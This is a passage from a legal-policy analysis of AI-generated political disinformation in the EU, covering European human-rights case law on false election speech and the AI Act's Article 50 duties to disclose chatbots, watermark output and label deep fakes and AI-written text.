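If the law forbids falsehood, someone must decide what is false. McIntyre, Yousefi and Sánchez Galera (2026), in *Regulatory Innovations and Policy Options for Synthetic Media and Digital Democracy*, draw on Farkas and Schou, who regard laws that police the truth as veiled censorship. Farkas and Schou blame the present crisis on a lack of democratic participation and call for "more politics" instead of "more truth". McIntyre and colleagues agree that authorities should not decide what is true, but they would keep some detection and moderation. The objection is strong when a claim concerns, say, the effects of a tax, because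 experts disagree and the government has a stake in the answer, but it is a weak argument against restricting the withdrawal video, because election authorities already keep the list of candidates. Without such a law, someone still has to decide. In the Irish case, Meta did so under its own standards, and Helberger and colleagues warn about the concentration of communicative power in a few technology companies.

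A second objection is that restriction is paternalistic, because it overrides adults' choices for their own good. Critics can call an influence manipulative to dismiss choices they consider irrational, which in politics could include votes for parties that educated people dislike. But a ban on videos that fake a candidate's withdrawal does not depend on whom voters support. It also protects people who never saw the video, because the election result binds them too.

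Vague rules put satire at risk because a comedian who fears a fine may drop the joke. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* uses the word "foefakes" for attacks in obviously fictional scenes, such as a candidate dressed as Darth Vader, which their makers often call satire. Since anyone can claim afterwards to have been joking, a fair test would be what an ordinary viewer would have understood from the post as it appeared. This test would protect the Darth Vader example but probably not the withdrawal video.

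Anonymous speech matters most to people who would be in danger if they showed their faces. McIntyre and colleagues describe an exhibition that used AI images to illustrate the statements of 32 refugees held in Australia's offshore detention centres, which reporters could not enter. The organisers disclosed that the images were artificial. A duty to name the maker of every image could silence such witnesses, but a label need only identify the image as AI-generated. Remaining anonymous also differs from posing as a local voter, as the foreign contractor does.

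Restrictions may also favour incumbents. Governing parties write the rules and often choose the people who enforce them, and a challenger who faces a complaint in the last week of a campaign loses time even if the complaint fails. New parties gain more from cheap production tools and have fewer lawyers to check their posts. But having no rules does not reliably help challengers either. In Hungary, the governing party used deceptive AI the most. The danger of bias is therefore mainly a reason for independent enforcement and quick appeals.

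### The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines

The EU's best-known ethical text on AI is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an independent expert group appointed by the Commission published in April 2019. It sets out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

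Three of the guidelines' seven requirements bear most directly on political content. Under human agency, the guidelines warn about AI that influences people through mechanisms they can hardly detect. Transparency includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Societal well-being includes taking care when AI is used in elections. Privacy also matters when campaigns profile voters, and fairness matters when images spread racist stereotypes. None of the seven specifically concerns a person's likeness, although the guidelines name respect for human dignity among the rights they are based on.

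The AI Act refers to the guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but create no duties. Recital 27 describes the seven requirements as non-binding principles that developers should build into AI models where possible, and that should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Courts can use recitals to interpret an unclear article, but no authority can fine anyone for breaching recital 27.

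This lack of enforcement was the main criticism from the start. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, called the result "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 and complained that the group had dropped its "red lines", the uses of AI that it would have ruled out entirely. The AI Act partly addresses his criticism by banning some practices and making some transparency compulsory, but the criticism still applies to every principle that no binding article covers.

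### What are voters owed?

People who accept that AI content can wrong voters disagree about the remedy. Some would require only disclosure, some would limit manipulative techniques, and some would limit harmful falsehoods. The table applies each position to three cases.

| Position | Unlabelled withdrawal video | Labelled sexual deep fake of a candidate | Accurate chatbot that exploits a voter's panic |
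|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Needs a label | Allowed | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI |
| Limits on manipulative technique | Forbidden, as trickery | Usually allowed | Forbidden |
| Limits on harmful falsehood | Forbidden | Usually allowed | Allowed |

Disclosure rules leave the judgement to voters, and officials need only establish that AI made the content, not whether its message is true. But dishonest senders will not label their work, and the rules do not cover lies written by people. Only limits on technique cover a chatbot whose claims are accurate. They are also the hardest to draft, since ordinary speeches use fear and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Limits on falsehood apply whatever tool the liar used, and are easiest to defend for facts that officials can check in a register, such as who is standing and when polling stations open.

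All three positions usually allow the labelled sexual deep fake, because they concern what voters are owed, and the person it wrongs is the candidate. Protecting her requires a separate rule about consent. South Australia combines several of these approaches, according to The Point's *Deepfakes are changing political campaigning for the worse* (2026). It has had a law on truth in political advertising for forty years, and has more recently required labels on political advertisements that contain AI material and banned electoral advertisements that use AI to depict people without their consent. The consent rule would cover even an obvious joke if a party used it in an electoral advertisement, but not a comedian's own sketch.

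## Do fundamental rights protect false political content made with AI?

Fundamental rights protect much false political speech, whether or not AI helped make it, because public authorities must justify restricting speech. Protection is weakest for a factual claim that the sender knows is false and that could stop people voting as they wish. Authorities may therefore act against the withdrawal video, but how severely they may act depends on who sent it, what that person knew and how many voters it reached.

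### Which rights are involved?

Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. It corresponds to Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 52(3) of the Charter requires Article 11 to offer at least the same protection. Neither Article 10 nor Article 11 requires information to be true. The Charter and the Convention both deny protection to people who use a right to destroy the rights of others, but the European Court of Human Rights applies this exception only in extreme cases, such as Holocaust denial.

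The candidate in the video also has rights. Article 7 of the Charter protects her private life and Article 8 her personal data, which include her face and voice. Article 8 of the Convention covers both. Article 21 of the Charter forbids discrimination, so officials could breach it if they acted against fakes of governing-party candidates but ignored fakes of opposing candidates. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court, both to the candidate and to anyone whose video an authority wrongly removes.

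The Charter's voting rights do not apply to national elections. Article 39 covers elections to the European Parliament, and Article 40 covers municipal elections. Article 3 of Protocol 1 to the Convention requires states to hold free parliamentary elections, in conditions that let voters express their opinions freely, but it does not cover the election of a president. As De Naeyer (2026) notes in *The Bradshaw Show*, the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint by the Romanian presidential candidate Călin Georgescu for this reason. If the candidate in the video is standing for president, as Catherine Connolly was, none of these election rights applies, though a state can still rely on voters' interests to justify a limit on speech.

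Fundamental rights bind public authorities but do not directly bind a rival political party. A national law against election lies may fall outside the Charter if it does not apply EU law, but it must still comply with the Convention.

### A forged newspaper and two local campaigns

The closest precedent for the withdrawal video involves a forged newspaper. Sergey Salov, a lawyer in Donetsk, represented the Socialist candidate in Ukraine's 1999 presidential election. According to *Salov v. Ukraine* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights' preliminary decision on his complaint, he obtained copies of a fake issue of *Holos Ukrayiny*, the parliament's newspaper. In it, the speaker of parliament appeared to announce that President Leonid Kuchma, who was seeking re-election, had died and that criminals around him had staged a coup. Prosecutors accused Salov of distributing it on 30 and 31 October,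 the day before the first round of voting and the day itself.

He had eight copies, and the trial court initially found that he had given the paper to only five people. It sent the case back for further investigation, but a higher court overturned that decision. The trial court then convicted him of interfering with citizens' right to vote. After more than seven months in custody, he received a five-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, and a fine of about €33. He also lost his licence to practise law. A lesser offence of spreading untrue information about a candidate carried a fine of about €10 to €20.

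In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10, although it accepted that the offence was clear enough, that giving voters true information was a legitimate aim, and that the report of Kuchma's death was a false statement of fact. Salov had not produced the forgery and had expressed doubts about it, and the Ukrainian courts had not proved that he meant to deceive anyone. The Court also noted that the newspaper had little impact and that the penalty was very severe. It added that Article 10 does not forbid people to discuss or pass on information they strongly suspect is untrue, because such a ban would stop them from commenting on claims in the media. In a separate opinion, Judge Mularoni found a violation only because the penalty was so severe, and stressed that what Salov had done was serious.

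The majority's reasoning strongly protects a voter who forwards the withdrawal video with the question "Is this real?", though Mularoni's might allow a small fine for forwarding it. Neither approach gives much protection to the campaign team, which made the video, knew it was false and published it to a large audience.

Two Polish cases concern how quickly courts rule on false campaign claims. Polish election law lets a candidate ask a court to stop the spread of untrue campaign material, and the court must decide within 24 hours. Voorhoof (2019), in *European Court of Human Rights*, describes the case of Zenon Brzeziński, a council candidate whose 2006 brochure accused local politicians of arranging to profit from their posts. A court telephoned him in the morning and held the hearing without him at 1.30 that afternoon. It banned the brochure and ordered him to apologise, publish a correction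 and pay 5,000 zlotys to charity.

Nearly thirteen years later, the Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10 because the Polish courts had immediately treated his remarks as lies and expected him to prove them true, without asking whether he had a credible factual basis or had taken reasonable care. His language was also within the limits of normal exaggeration in local politics. The court did not object to the fast procedure.

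In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. Jan Staniszewski edited a free newsletter that attacked a mayor standing for re-election. It put the municipality's debt at 10 million zlotys, when the real figure was about 7.8 million, and said the mayor had more than 40 hectares of land, when he had 19. Staniszewski heard about the case at 10.45 one morning and had to appear in court at nine the next day. The Polish court seized two issues and ordered him to apologise and pay 10,000 zlotys. The European Court ruled against him largely because he offered no evidence for his figures and did not dispute on appeal that they were false. It accepted the short notice because the case was simple and he had a lawyer for the appeal.

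Courts can therefore rule quickly on false factual claims if the speaker has a real chance to answer. The withdrawal video is an easier case than Brzeziński's brochure, because election officials can check whether someone is still a candidate. But even the Polish procedure might be too slow. The first court has 24 hours to rule, the losing side has 24 hours to appeal, and the appeal court has another 24. If everyone used the full time, the final ruling would come on polling day.

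### Must the state protect elections from lies?

In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), three British members of parliament, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the United Kingdom had neither properly investigated Russian interference in its elections nor put adequate protection in place. According to *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections*, the judgment is the first to recognise that disinformation can engage the right to free elections. It became final in December 2025, when the court refused to send the case to its Grand Chamber.

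The judges held that a state may have to take protective measures if there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference would impair the "very essence" of voters' rights. States have no separate duty to investigate every credible allegation, but a flagrant failure to investigate could breach Article 3 of Protocol 1 if it left the state unable to protect its voters. States do not have to wait for proof that interference affected an election result, which the judges accepted may be impossible to obtain.

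The judges ruled unanimously for the United Kingdom. Its response had started poorly, but two parliamentary committees had investigated, Parliament had passed three relevant laws, and the government had set up a disinformation unit and a task force. The judges saw no international consensus on which measures work, so they gave states wide discretion. They also warned that measures against disinformation can themselves violate Article 10, especially before an election, and that governments could use them to interfere in their own elections.

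Judge András Jakab wanted clearer guidance. De Naeyer reports that he proposed sorting measures into those the Convention forbids, those it permits if they are proportionate and those it may require. His examples of permissible measures included identity checks, limits on how fast posts spread and better data access for researchers.

Of the four versions of the withdrawal video, only the foreign contractor's clearly falls within this duty. De Naeyer points out that the judgment leaves open what a state must do about disinformation from domestic politicians or from the government itself. Even in the contractor's case, a state with reasonable protection in place would probably not breach the Convention by failing to stop one video.

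### The proportionality test and the ban on RT France

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right, meaning that it must not empty the right of its content. The limit must also pursue an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. It must be proportionate, so a court will ask, among other things, whether a milder measure would have worked as well.

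*RT France v Council*, decided by the General Court of the EU in July 2022, shows how demanding this test is in an emergency. RT France was a French-language television channel financed by the Russian state. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council banned its broadcasts across the EU, on television and online. The channel argued that the ban violated its freedom of expression and that the Council should have heard its side before imposing the ban.

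The General Court rejected the challenge. It held that the ban had a legal basis in the EU's foreign policy and sanctions powers. The ban respected the essence of free expression because it was temporary and reversible, and the channel could still do research and interviews in the EU. It was meant to protect public order and security from a propaganda campaign and to put pressure on Russia to end the war. The judges pointed to broadcasts that supported Russia's account of the invasion, and concluded that milder measures, such as a warning banner or a ban on particular content, would have been less effective. They also found that the urgency justified imposing the ban without first hearing the channel.

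The ruling gives the EU considerable room to act against state propaganda, but the circumstances were exceptional. The General Court was dealing with a broadcaster that was controlled by a foreign state and systematically supported an ongoing war of aggression. A government could not easily rely on the ruling to shut down the AI news site in the running example over one false story.

### A label, removal or a criminal penalty?

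The table applies the test to three measures against the withdrawal video, on the assumption that each has a proper legal basis and is meant to let voters make a free and informed choice.

| Question | Mandatory AI label | Removal | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the essence of expression intact? | Yes, the video stays online | Yes, if people can still report on it and discuss it | Yes, if the offence is narrow |
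| Is the measure suitable? | Only if the sender complies and viewers notice | Yes, if it happens within hours | Partly, since punishment comes after the vote but may deter |
| Would something milder work? | Probably not | Possibly a label or correction, if there is time | Often removal or a modest fine |
| Is the burden acceptable? | Usually | For a plain falsehood, yes | Depends on intent, reach and sentence |

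A mandatory label is the easiest measure to justify. The strongest objection is that the state would be forcing people to say something about their own speech. In *Bradshaw*, the European Court of Human Rights recalled its rulings against Russia's "foreign agent" labels, which the authorities applied arbitrarily and which spread suspicion of independent voices. The comparison with AI labels is weak, because an AI label describes how someone made a video and is not a judgement on the speaker. It would be stronger if officials required labels only on their critics' posts, or if the label implied that all AI-made content was false.

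Removal is harder to justify because it stops everyone from seeing the video. With three days left, however, a label may not undo the false belief in time, and nobody has a legitimate interest in persuading voters that a candidate has withdrawn when she has not. A removal order should usually be proportionate if an independent body confirms the facts, the sender can appeal quickly, and the order covers only posts that present the video as genuine. A news programme must remain free to show the video when explaining the hoax. The order should not close the sender's whole account, since that would also silence lawful speech.

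Whether a criminal penalty is justified depends on the sender. The campaign team made the video and intended to deceive, so a proportionate fine could be justified, and perhaps a heavier sentence if the deception was large. The case for punishing the contractor is stronger because they secretly worked for a foreign state, although prosecutors may never reach someone outside the EU. The supporter could be punished for deliberately deceiving strangers, but Salov's case weighs against imprisoning a private person with a small audience. The news site's operator may have believed the story. Publishing it without any check was careless, but a correction and a civil penalty would probably be enough.

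De Naeyer thinks the European Court of Human Rights has not settled whether states may make disinformation itself a crime. In *Avagyan v. Russia*, the court accepted the legal basis of an offence of deliberately spreading untrue information but criticised how Russian courts had applied it. In *Bradshaw*, it cited United Nations advice against vague bans, but it also counted new British offences in the government's favour without testing them against Article 10 of the Convention.

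### Satire and invented words

Satire often depends on saying false things about real people. In *Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News v. Austria* (2007), a magazine had jokingly invented a quote in which the skier Stephan Eberharter was delighted by a rival's broken leg and hoped the rival would break the other one. Austrian courts convicted the journalist of defamation, partly because a hasty reader might take the quote seriously. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10 because an average reader could recognise the humour.

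Composite images can have the same protection. *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a painting that placed newspaper photographs of public figures' heads on naked bodies in sexual poses. A politician shown in it obtained an order against exhibiting it. The Strasbourg court held by four votes to three that the order violated Article 10. The majority reasoned that satire naturally exaggerates and distorts reality, and that the painting was obviously not meant to show real events.

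That case should not be read as permitting sexual deep fakes. The painted bodies were cartoonish, whereas a realistic video could humiliate someone in a way viewers cannot easily dismiss. The candidate's right to private life would therefore weigh more heavily, even if the video carried a label.

The Court of Justice took a similar approach to parody in *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014), a copyright case about a Flemish nationalist politician who adapted a comic-book cover for a calendar. A parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery. National courts must then balance freedom of expression against the rights of the work's owners, who may have a legitimate interest in not being associated with a discriminatory message.

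The withdrawal video would fail the audience test used in the Austrian cases if nothing in it or around it showed that it was a joke. A comedian who showed the candidate withdrawing to become queen of the moon would have a much stronger defence. If someone else later removed the moon reference and reposted the video, the comedian should not be liable for the new version. The AI Act's lighter labelling rule for evidently satirical work also reflects the protection of satire.

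### Is AI output anyone's expression?

Neither the Court of Justice nor the Strasbourg court appears to have decided whether AI output as such is protected expression. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaffirms that states must secure Convention rights as technology changes, but it does not bind courts. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a US federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

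A model has no rights under the Charter or the Convention, so any protection must come from the rights of people or companies. In the simplest case, a person asks for a video, chooses a version and publishes it. The message is then that person's expression, just as it would be if a film crew had produced it. In *Salov*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that Article 10 protects the form in which ideas are conveyed as well as their substance. Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) argue in *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* that sending tailored political messages to selected groups is an exercise of free expression. The same reasoning applies to a party that uses AI to write those messages.

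Nobody at the news site reviews the software's output, but the operator decided to run the software and publish whatever it produced, so the article is best treated as the operator's expression. The operator therefore has responsibilities as well as rights. In *Staniszewski*, the European Court of Human Rights tied journalists' protection to good faith and reasonable checks. An operator who has removed every check can hardly claim to meet that standard.

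AI companies may also claim protection under Article 10, which covers companies. Their claim is strongest when they deliberately give a chatbot a viewpoint, as X did with the instruction that affected how Grok explained posts about abortion. It is weaker when a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a candidate has withdrawn and nobody at the company intended to say so. Requiring the company to correct that error would not suppress any opinion.

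The audience's right to receive information applies even if the information has no author. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the Strasbourg court upheld a complaint from a company that wanted to receive Soviet television by satellite, and confirmed that Article 10 covers the technical means of receiving information. On this view, a ban on political answers from chatbots would restrict voters' rights even if the answers were nobody's speech. But the judges in *Bradshaw* accepted that disinformation can interfere with this right. The right therefore gives good protection to a chatbot's accurate summary of party programmes but very little to news it invents.

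### Does automated mass posting deserve less protection?

If someone posts an opinion through 10,000 fake accounts, the law can restrict the pretence that 10,000 people agree while leaving that person free to hold and express the opinion. De Naeyer argues that removing networks of fake accounts raises fewer free-speech concerns than removing posts by real individuals, because the accounts do not represent genuine users. This argument is persuasive for the foreign contractor, whose accounts pose as local voters, but less so for a charity that openly uses one automated account to publish polling-station opening times.

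Case law already allows some limits on the means and volume of political speech. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the Strasbourg court upheld, by nine votes to eight, a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. Such bans are partly meant to stop wealthy groups from dominating debate, and an operator who can cheaply generate thousands of messages might have a similar advantage. But the group in that case could still use other media. A general ban on automated political posts would be much broader, and would also stop translation services, election reminders and openly run party accounts. Limits on fake identities and coordinated deception would target the problem more precisely.

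Identity checks, one of Jakab's suggestions, would make fake accounts harder to create, but they would also put dissidents at risk if their names leaked. A platform could instead check that an account belongs to one real person without publishing that person's name, although users would have to trust whoever holds the data.

### Too permissive or too close to censorship?

In *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation*, De Gregorio and Pollicino place the EU between two models. The liberal model, which draws on John Stuart Mill and the American idea of a free market in ideas, tolerates most falsehood so that people can discover the truth through debate. Illiberal states suppress falsehood directly. The EU mostly leaves content rules to its member states and uses procedural safeguards, risk assessments and cooperation with companies to regulate how content spreads.

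Some critics think Europe tolerates too much deception. The applicants in *Bradshaw* called the British measures "too little, too late". *Why Did the ECHR Deny Us the Right to Know* (Cristo, 2025) argues that the judgment seems to protect the legitimacy of governments elected amid Russian interference. *Democratic Crisis* (Dhirani and Zafar, 2025) says the laws that the court accepted are too slow for AI-generated manipulation. These criticisms are persuasive where a false claim can spread widely before any authority acts. But they do not show that the court should have ordered a particular remedy, because there is still little agreement about which remedies work.

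Other critics fear that officials will use disinformation as an excuse to silence opponents. Dhirani and Zafar themselves report complaints that the British disinformation unit had flagged legitimate criticism of government policy. The RT France ban raises a related concern, because ministers imposed it before any judge had examined the channel's broadcasts. Supporters can answer that the war required speed and that the channel could, and did, go to court afterwards. But a later hearing is a weaker safeguard during an election, because a party or newspaper silenced in the last three days before the vote cannot recover that time by winning in court months later.

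The human rights chapter *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* identifies a different weakness. Rights cases usually begin with an individual who can show personal harm, but manipulation may slightly distort public debate for millions of people. A candidate can easily explain how a video falsely reporting her withdrawal affected her, but a voter surrounded by thousands of slightly slanted posts may have no single decision, speaker or injury to complain about, even if the posts' combined effect on the election is greater.

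## What must be marked or labelled under the AI Act?

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, chatbots must tell people that they are AI, generators must mark what they produce, and anyone who uses AI professionally must label deep fakes and some AI-written text. The article does not ban any message, so even a false video complies if it is correctly marked and labelled. In the running example, the campaign team, the news site and the foreign contractor must all label the withdrawal video, but the unpaid supporter probably does not have to.

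The European Commission explained these duties in its final guidelines of 20 July 2026. Several duties can apply to the same item. For example, when a political party makes a deep fake video with a commercial generator, the generator's provider must mark the video and the party must label it. Article 50(3), on systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric data, rarely matters for published content.

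| Duty | Who must comply | Trigger | Main exceptions | Latest moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that a chatbot or bot is AI, 50(1) | Provider | The system is meant to interact directly with people | Obvious AI; authorised use against crime | First interaction |
| Mark output and make it detectable, 50(2) | Provider | The system generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text | Standard editing; no substantial change; authorised use against crime | When someone checks the content |
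| Label deep fakes, 50(4) | Deployer | The output is a deep fake | Authorised use against crime; lighter rule for evident satire and art | First exposure |
| Label text, 50(4) | Deployer | The text informs the public on a matter of public interest | Human review plus editorial responsibility; authorised use against crime | First exposure |

### Chatbots and social-media bots

Article 50(1) applies to systems that hold a two-way exchange with people, even if it is only a single question and answer. The European Commission includes bots on social networks, and it does not matter who starts the conversation. Software that replies to voters' comments from its own account must therefore disclose that it is AI. A person who pastes AI-written replies into her own account has no such duty, because voters are dealing with a human who uses AI. The rule still applies if a company merely gives an employee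 the power to intervene.

The notice must be clear and appear by the start of the first interaction. "You are interacting with an AI system" is usually enough. Calling the bot an "assistant" is too vague, and a sentence in the terms of use is too easy to miss. The bot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. Riskier conversations need reminders. The Commission's examples include health advice, financial advice and AI companions, but not political persuasion, although the list is open-ended and experiments have shown that a few minutes of conversation can shift opinions.

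A provider can skip the notice only if the use of AI is obvious, meaning that an average member of the foreseeable audience would have almost no doubt about it. General knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough. A political bot open to the whole public will rarely qualify, because its audience includes children and people who know little about AI.

The European Commission expects AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or managing correspondence for someone, to also disclose on whose behalf they act. An agent that telephoned voters for a party would therefore have to name the party, which voters need to know to judge the agent's arguments. But Article 50(1) only requires that people be informed that they are dealing with AI, so a court might not accept the wider duty.

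The provider must build in the notice. A party that has a chatbot built and releases it under its own name is the provider. If the party uses another company's chatbot unchanged, that company remains responsible.

### Marks inside AI output

Under Article 50(2), providers must both put machine-readable marks in their systems' output and make available a tool that can detect those marks. The rule also covers free and open-source generators, but not a model released without the software needed to make it a complete system.

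Standard editing is exempt from marking, as are changes that leave the meaning substantially intact. The European Commission gives spelling correction, noise removal and translation as examples. A machine-translated leaflet therefore needs no mark, but an AI summary of a manifesto does, as does a video with a cloned voice or a replaced face. If an AI tool for polishing people's posts changes their style or meaning, as several models did in the experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, its provider should mark the result.

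The Act requires the technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Robustness, for example, means that detection still works after ordinary alterations or a deliberate attack. Providers may take costs and the state of the art into account. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these requirements into concrete steps. For images, audio and video, signatories normally use two layers of marking:

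- **Signed metadata.** The generator attaches a record to the file stating that AI made or altered the content. A digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp make later tampering visible.
- **An invisible watermark.** The generator builds a signal into the pixels or sound itself, so that software can still find it after someone has altered the content.

The layers complement each other because metadata is easy to read but easily lost. A screenshot of a video, for example, does not contain the original file's metadata. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026), OpenAI similarly combines Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata, with SynthID, a watermark developed by Google. Providers may also keep logs or digital fingerprints of their output, but Bontcheva and colleagues do not accept these as a substitute for marks.

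Plain text cannot carry metadata, so signatories to the code need only watermark it, and only if it is at least 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long, or roughly 150 English words. Many social-media posts are shorter. A network of fake accounts could therefore publish thousands of short AI-written comments unmarked, even if the generator's provider followed the code exactly.

Each signatory must offer a free detection tool. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and authorities can use it without limit for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other heavy users if the tool is expensive to run. Signatories may limit text-watermark detection to verified experts because the results are less reliable. The tools look for the marks of particular generators, so a negative result does not prove that a video is genuine. Forensic software, which looks for traces of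 AI in content that has lost its marks, remains optional because Bontcheva and colleagues considered it too immature in June 2026.

Under Article 50(5), the person concerned must receive clear information at the first exposure. For marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone uses the detection tool, so a voter who never checks the withdrawal video learns nothing from its watermark. Someone who deliberately removes the marks does not breach Article 50(2), which binds only providers. Under the code, providers must prohibit removal in their terms of use, but open-source providers need only advise against it.

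### Is the withdrawal video a deep fake?

Deployers must label deep fakes under Article 50(4). The European Commission lists three conditions on its question-and-answer page and adds a fourth, the kind of subject shown, in the guidelines. The withdrawal video meets all four.

Content can closely resemble its subject without being a perfect copy. The deployer has to compare the two objectively, looking at distinctive features. The candidate's face and voice easily meet this criterion.

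An invented party secretary who announced the withdrawal would also count, because it is enough that the subject "can plausibly exist". The smiling AI-generated citizens in Polish campaign images might count too, if viewers would take them for real supporters. The Commission reasons that a realistic invented person can deceive people just as a copy of a real one can. Its reading stretches the Act's phrase "existing persons", and a court could prefer a narrower one.

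The subject must also be a person, object, place, entity or event. The withdrawal video shows both a person and an event (an announcement that never took place).

Finally, the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. A photorealistic image does not automatically qualify, but the withdrawal video does, because it appears to show a genuine statement. Intent is irrelevant, so the video published by the operator of the news site is a deep fake even if he believed the rumour, just like the one made by the campaign team.

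The foreseeable audience matters too. For chatbots, the European Commission asks what an average member of the audience would notice. For deep fakes, it tells deployers to consider children, older people and anyone with weaker digital skills, rather than use the average person as the standard. If the content would mislead those groups, that may be enough to require a label. A video posted publicly on a very large platform can reach all of them. Deployers do not have to anticipate every later repost, so a deployer who shows a clip only to a website's subscribers need not assume that the whole public will see it.

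This standard is stricter than the one the European Court of Human Rights applied to the invented quote in *Nikowitz*, where it was enough that an average reader could recognise the joke. A political joke could therefore need a label even if most people understand it. A stricter standard is easier to justify for a label than for a defamation conviction, because a label leaves the joke online.

### What the label must show

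People must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so the provider's hidden watermark does not count as one. Signatories to the code use the capital letters "AI" as the label's main element. They can design their own label or use a free EU icon, which comes in a basic version and in versions with the word "generated" or "modified". Bontcheva and colleagues report that in user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood labels better when the labels included such a word.

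A video should show the label at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. The code recommends keeping it on screen throughout where appropriate. An audio deep fake needs a spoken notice at the start or another sound the public has learned to recognise. The label should normally form part of the content or appear on top of it. A line in a collapsed description would not be enough for the withdrawal video.

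Article 50(5) requires the label to appear by the time each person is first exposed to the content. A viewer who joins a live stream halfway through misses the opening notice, so the European Commission expects further notices where possible. Even a perfect label does not tell a voter that the candidate is still standing for election, and according to the code, the label is not meant to show whether content is trustworthy.

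### Satire must be evident

A deep fake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still be disclosed, but the deployer may choose a form that does not spoil the work. A comedy programme could put the label beside the video window on its website instead of across the sketch. Bontcheva and colleagues also mention end credits, but this is hard to reconcile with their own requirement that viewers learn of the deep fake no later than their first exposure to it.

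The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. It considers the work's style, where it appears and what the audience expects there, and it requires an ordinary label if the satire is unclear. A deadpan video on a party account announcing a candidate's withdrawal would need that label, even if its makers later called it satire. A video in which the candidate withdraws to become queen of the moon would be evidently satirical. It may not be a deep fake at all, since the definition excludes unrealistic scenes that cannot mislead anyone.

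The Commission adds that when a work both informs and entertains, the informative side always prevails. This seems too rigid for political comedy. A satirical news programme might use a deep fake of a finance minister to explain a real budget. Even if viewers understood the joke, the guidelines would still require the full label.

The lighter rule also has a practical drawback. A label beside the sketch is lost when someone copies the video to another site, and that person has not used AI and has no duty to label it again. A small sign inside the frame would interfere slightly more with the comedy but would usually survive copying.

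### AI-written text about public affairs

Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which clearly include politics and democratic processes. Text counts as published if it is open to an indefinite and fairly large number of readers. This covers a newspaper behind a paywall, but not a small private group chat or a chatbot's answer to one user. If a chatbot falsely tells a voter that a candidate has withdrawn, the rules on chatbot disclosure and marking apply, but Article 50(4) does not require anyone to label the answer.

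No label is necessary if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has gone through human review or editorial control. According to the European Commission, a reviewer with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system check the text does not count. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved an article, the exemption no longer applies. Readers should be able to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

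News organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Bontcheva and colleagues ask other signatories to write down who is responsible and how texts are reviewed, but not to document each review. A party could use the exemption for a speech or manifesto that AI drafted and its staff checked. Much AI-written campaign text will therefore carry no label, which is reasonable if the main concern is that someone answers for the content.

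The exemption gives less protection when the reviewer is dishonest. A press officer who knowingly approves a false claim has not carried out the fact-check that the Commission describes. But Article 50(4) mentions only "human review or editorial control", so a party could argue that any real review is enough. The exemption does not apply to deep fakes, so the publisher must label the withdrawal video even if an editor approves it.

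### Private individuals and the missing mayor

The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to individuals who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The European Commission interpreted this exemption narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which it opened to consultation in May 2026. Under the draft, making a deep fake public is not a purely personal activity if the deep fake could affect debate on a matter of public interest. In the Commission's example, a resident who makes a deep fake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and shares it on social media would have to label it.

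The European Commission's final guidelines omit this example and the reasoning behind it. Instead, their list of uses that need no label includes deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media, with no exception for politics or for posts with a large audience.

This leaves much unpaid political activity outside the labelling duty, including the supporter's withdrawal video. But someone who regularly earns money from such posts is acting professionally, so an influencer who lives on advertising revenue must label deep fakes. An association cannot use the exemption because it is not an individual. If a volunteer makes a video on a party's behalf, the party must label it.

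A party can still benefit from an unlabelled deep fake that it did not commission. If its official account reposts the supporter's video, the party does not become a deployer, because it has not used the AI system. Nobody then has a duty under Article 50(4) to label the video, even though the party may have shown it to hundreds of thousands of followers. The Commission only encourages professional distributors to tell audiences about the AI origin. An authority could act if the party had secretly asked the supporter to make the video, but it would have to prove the request.

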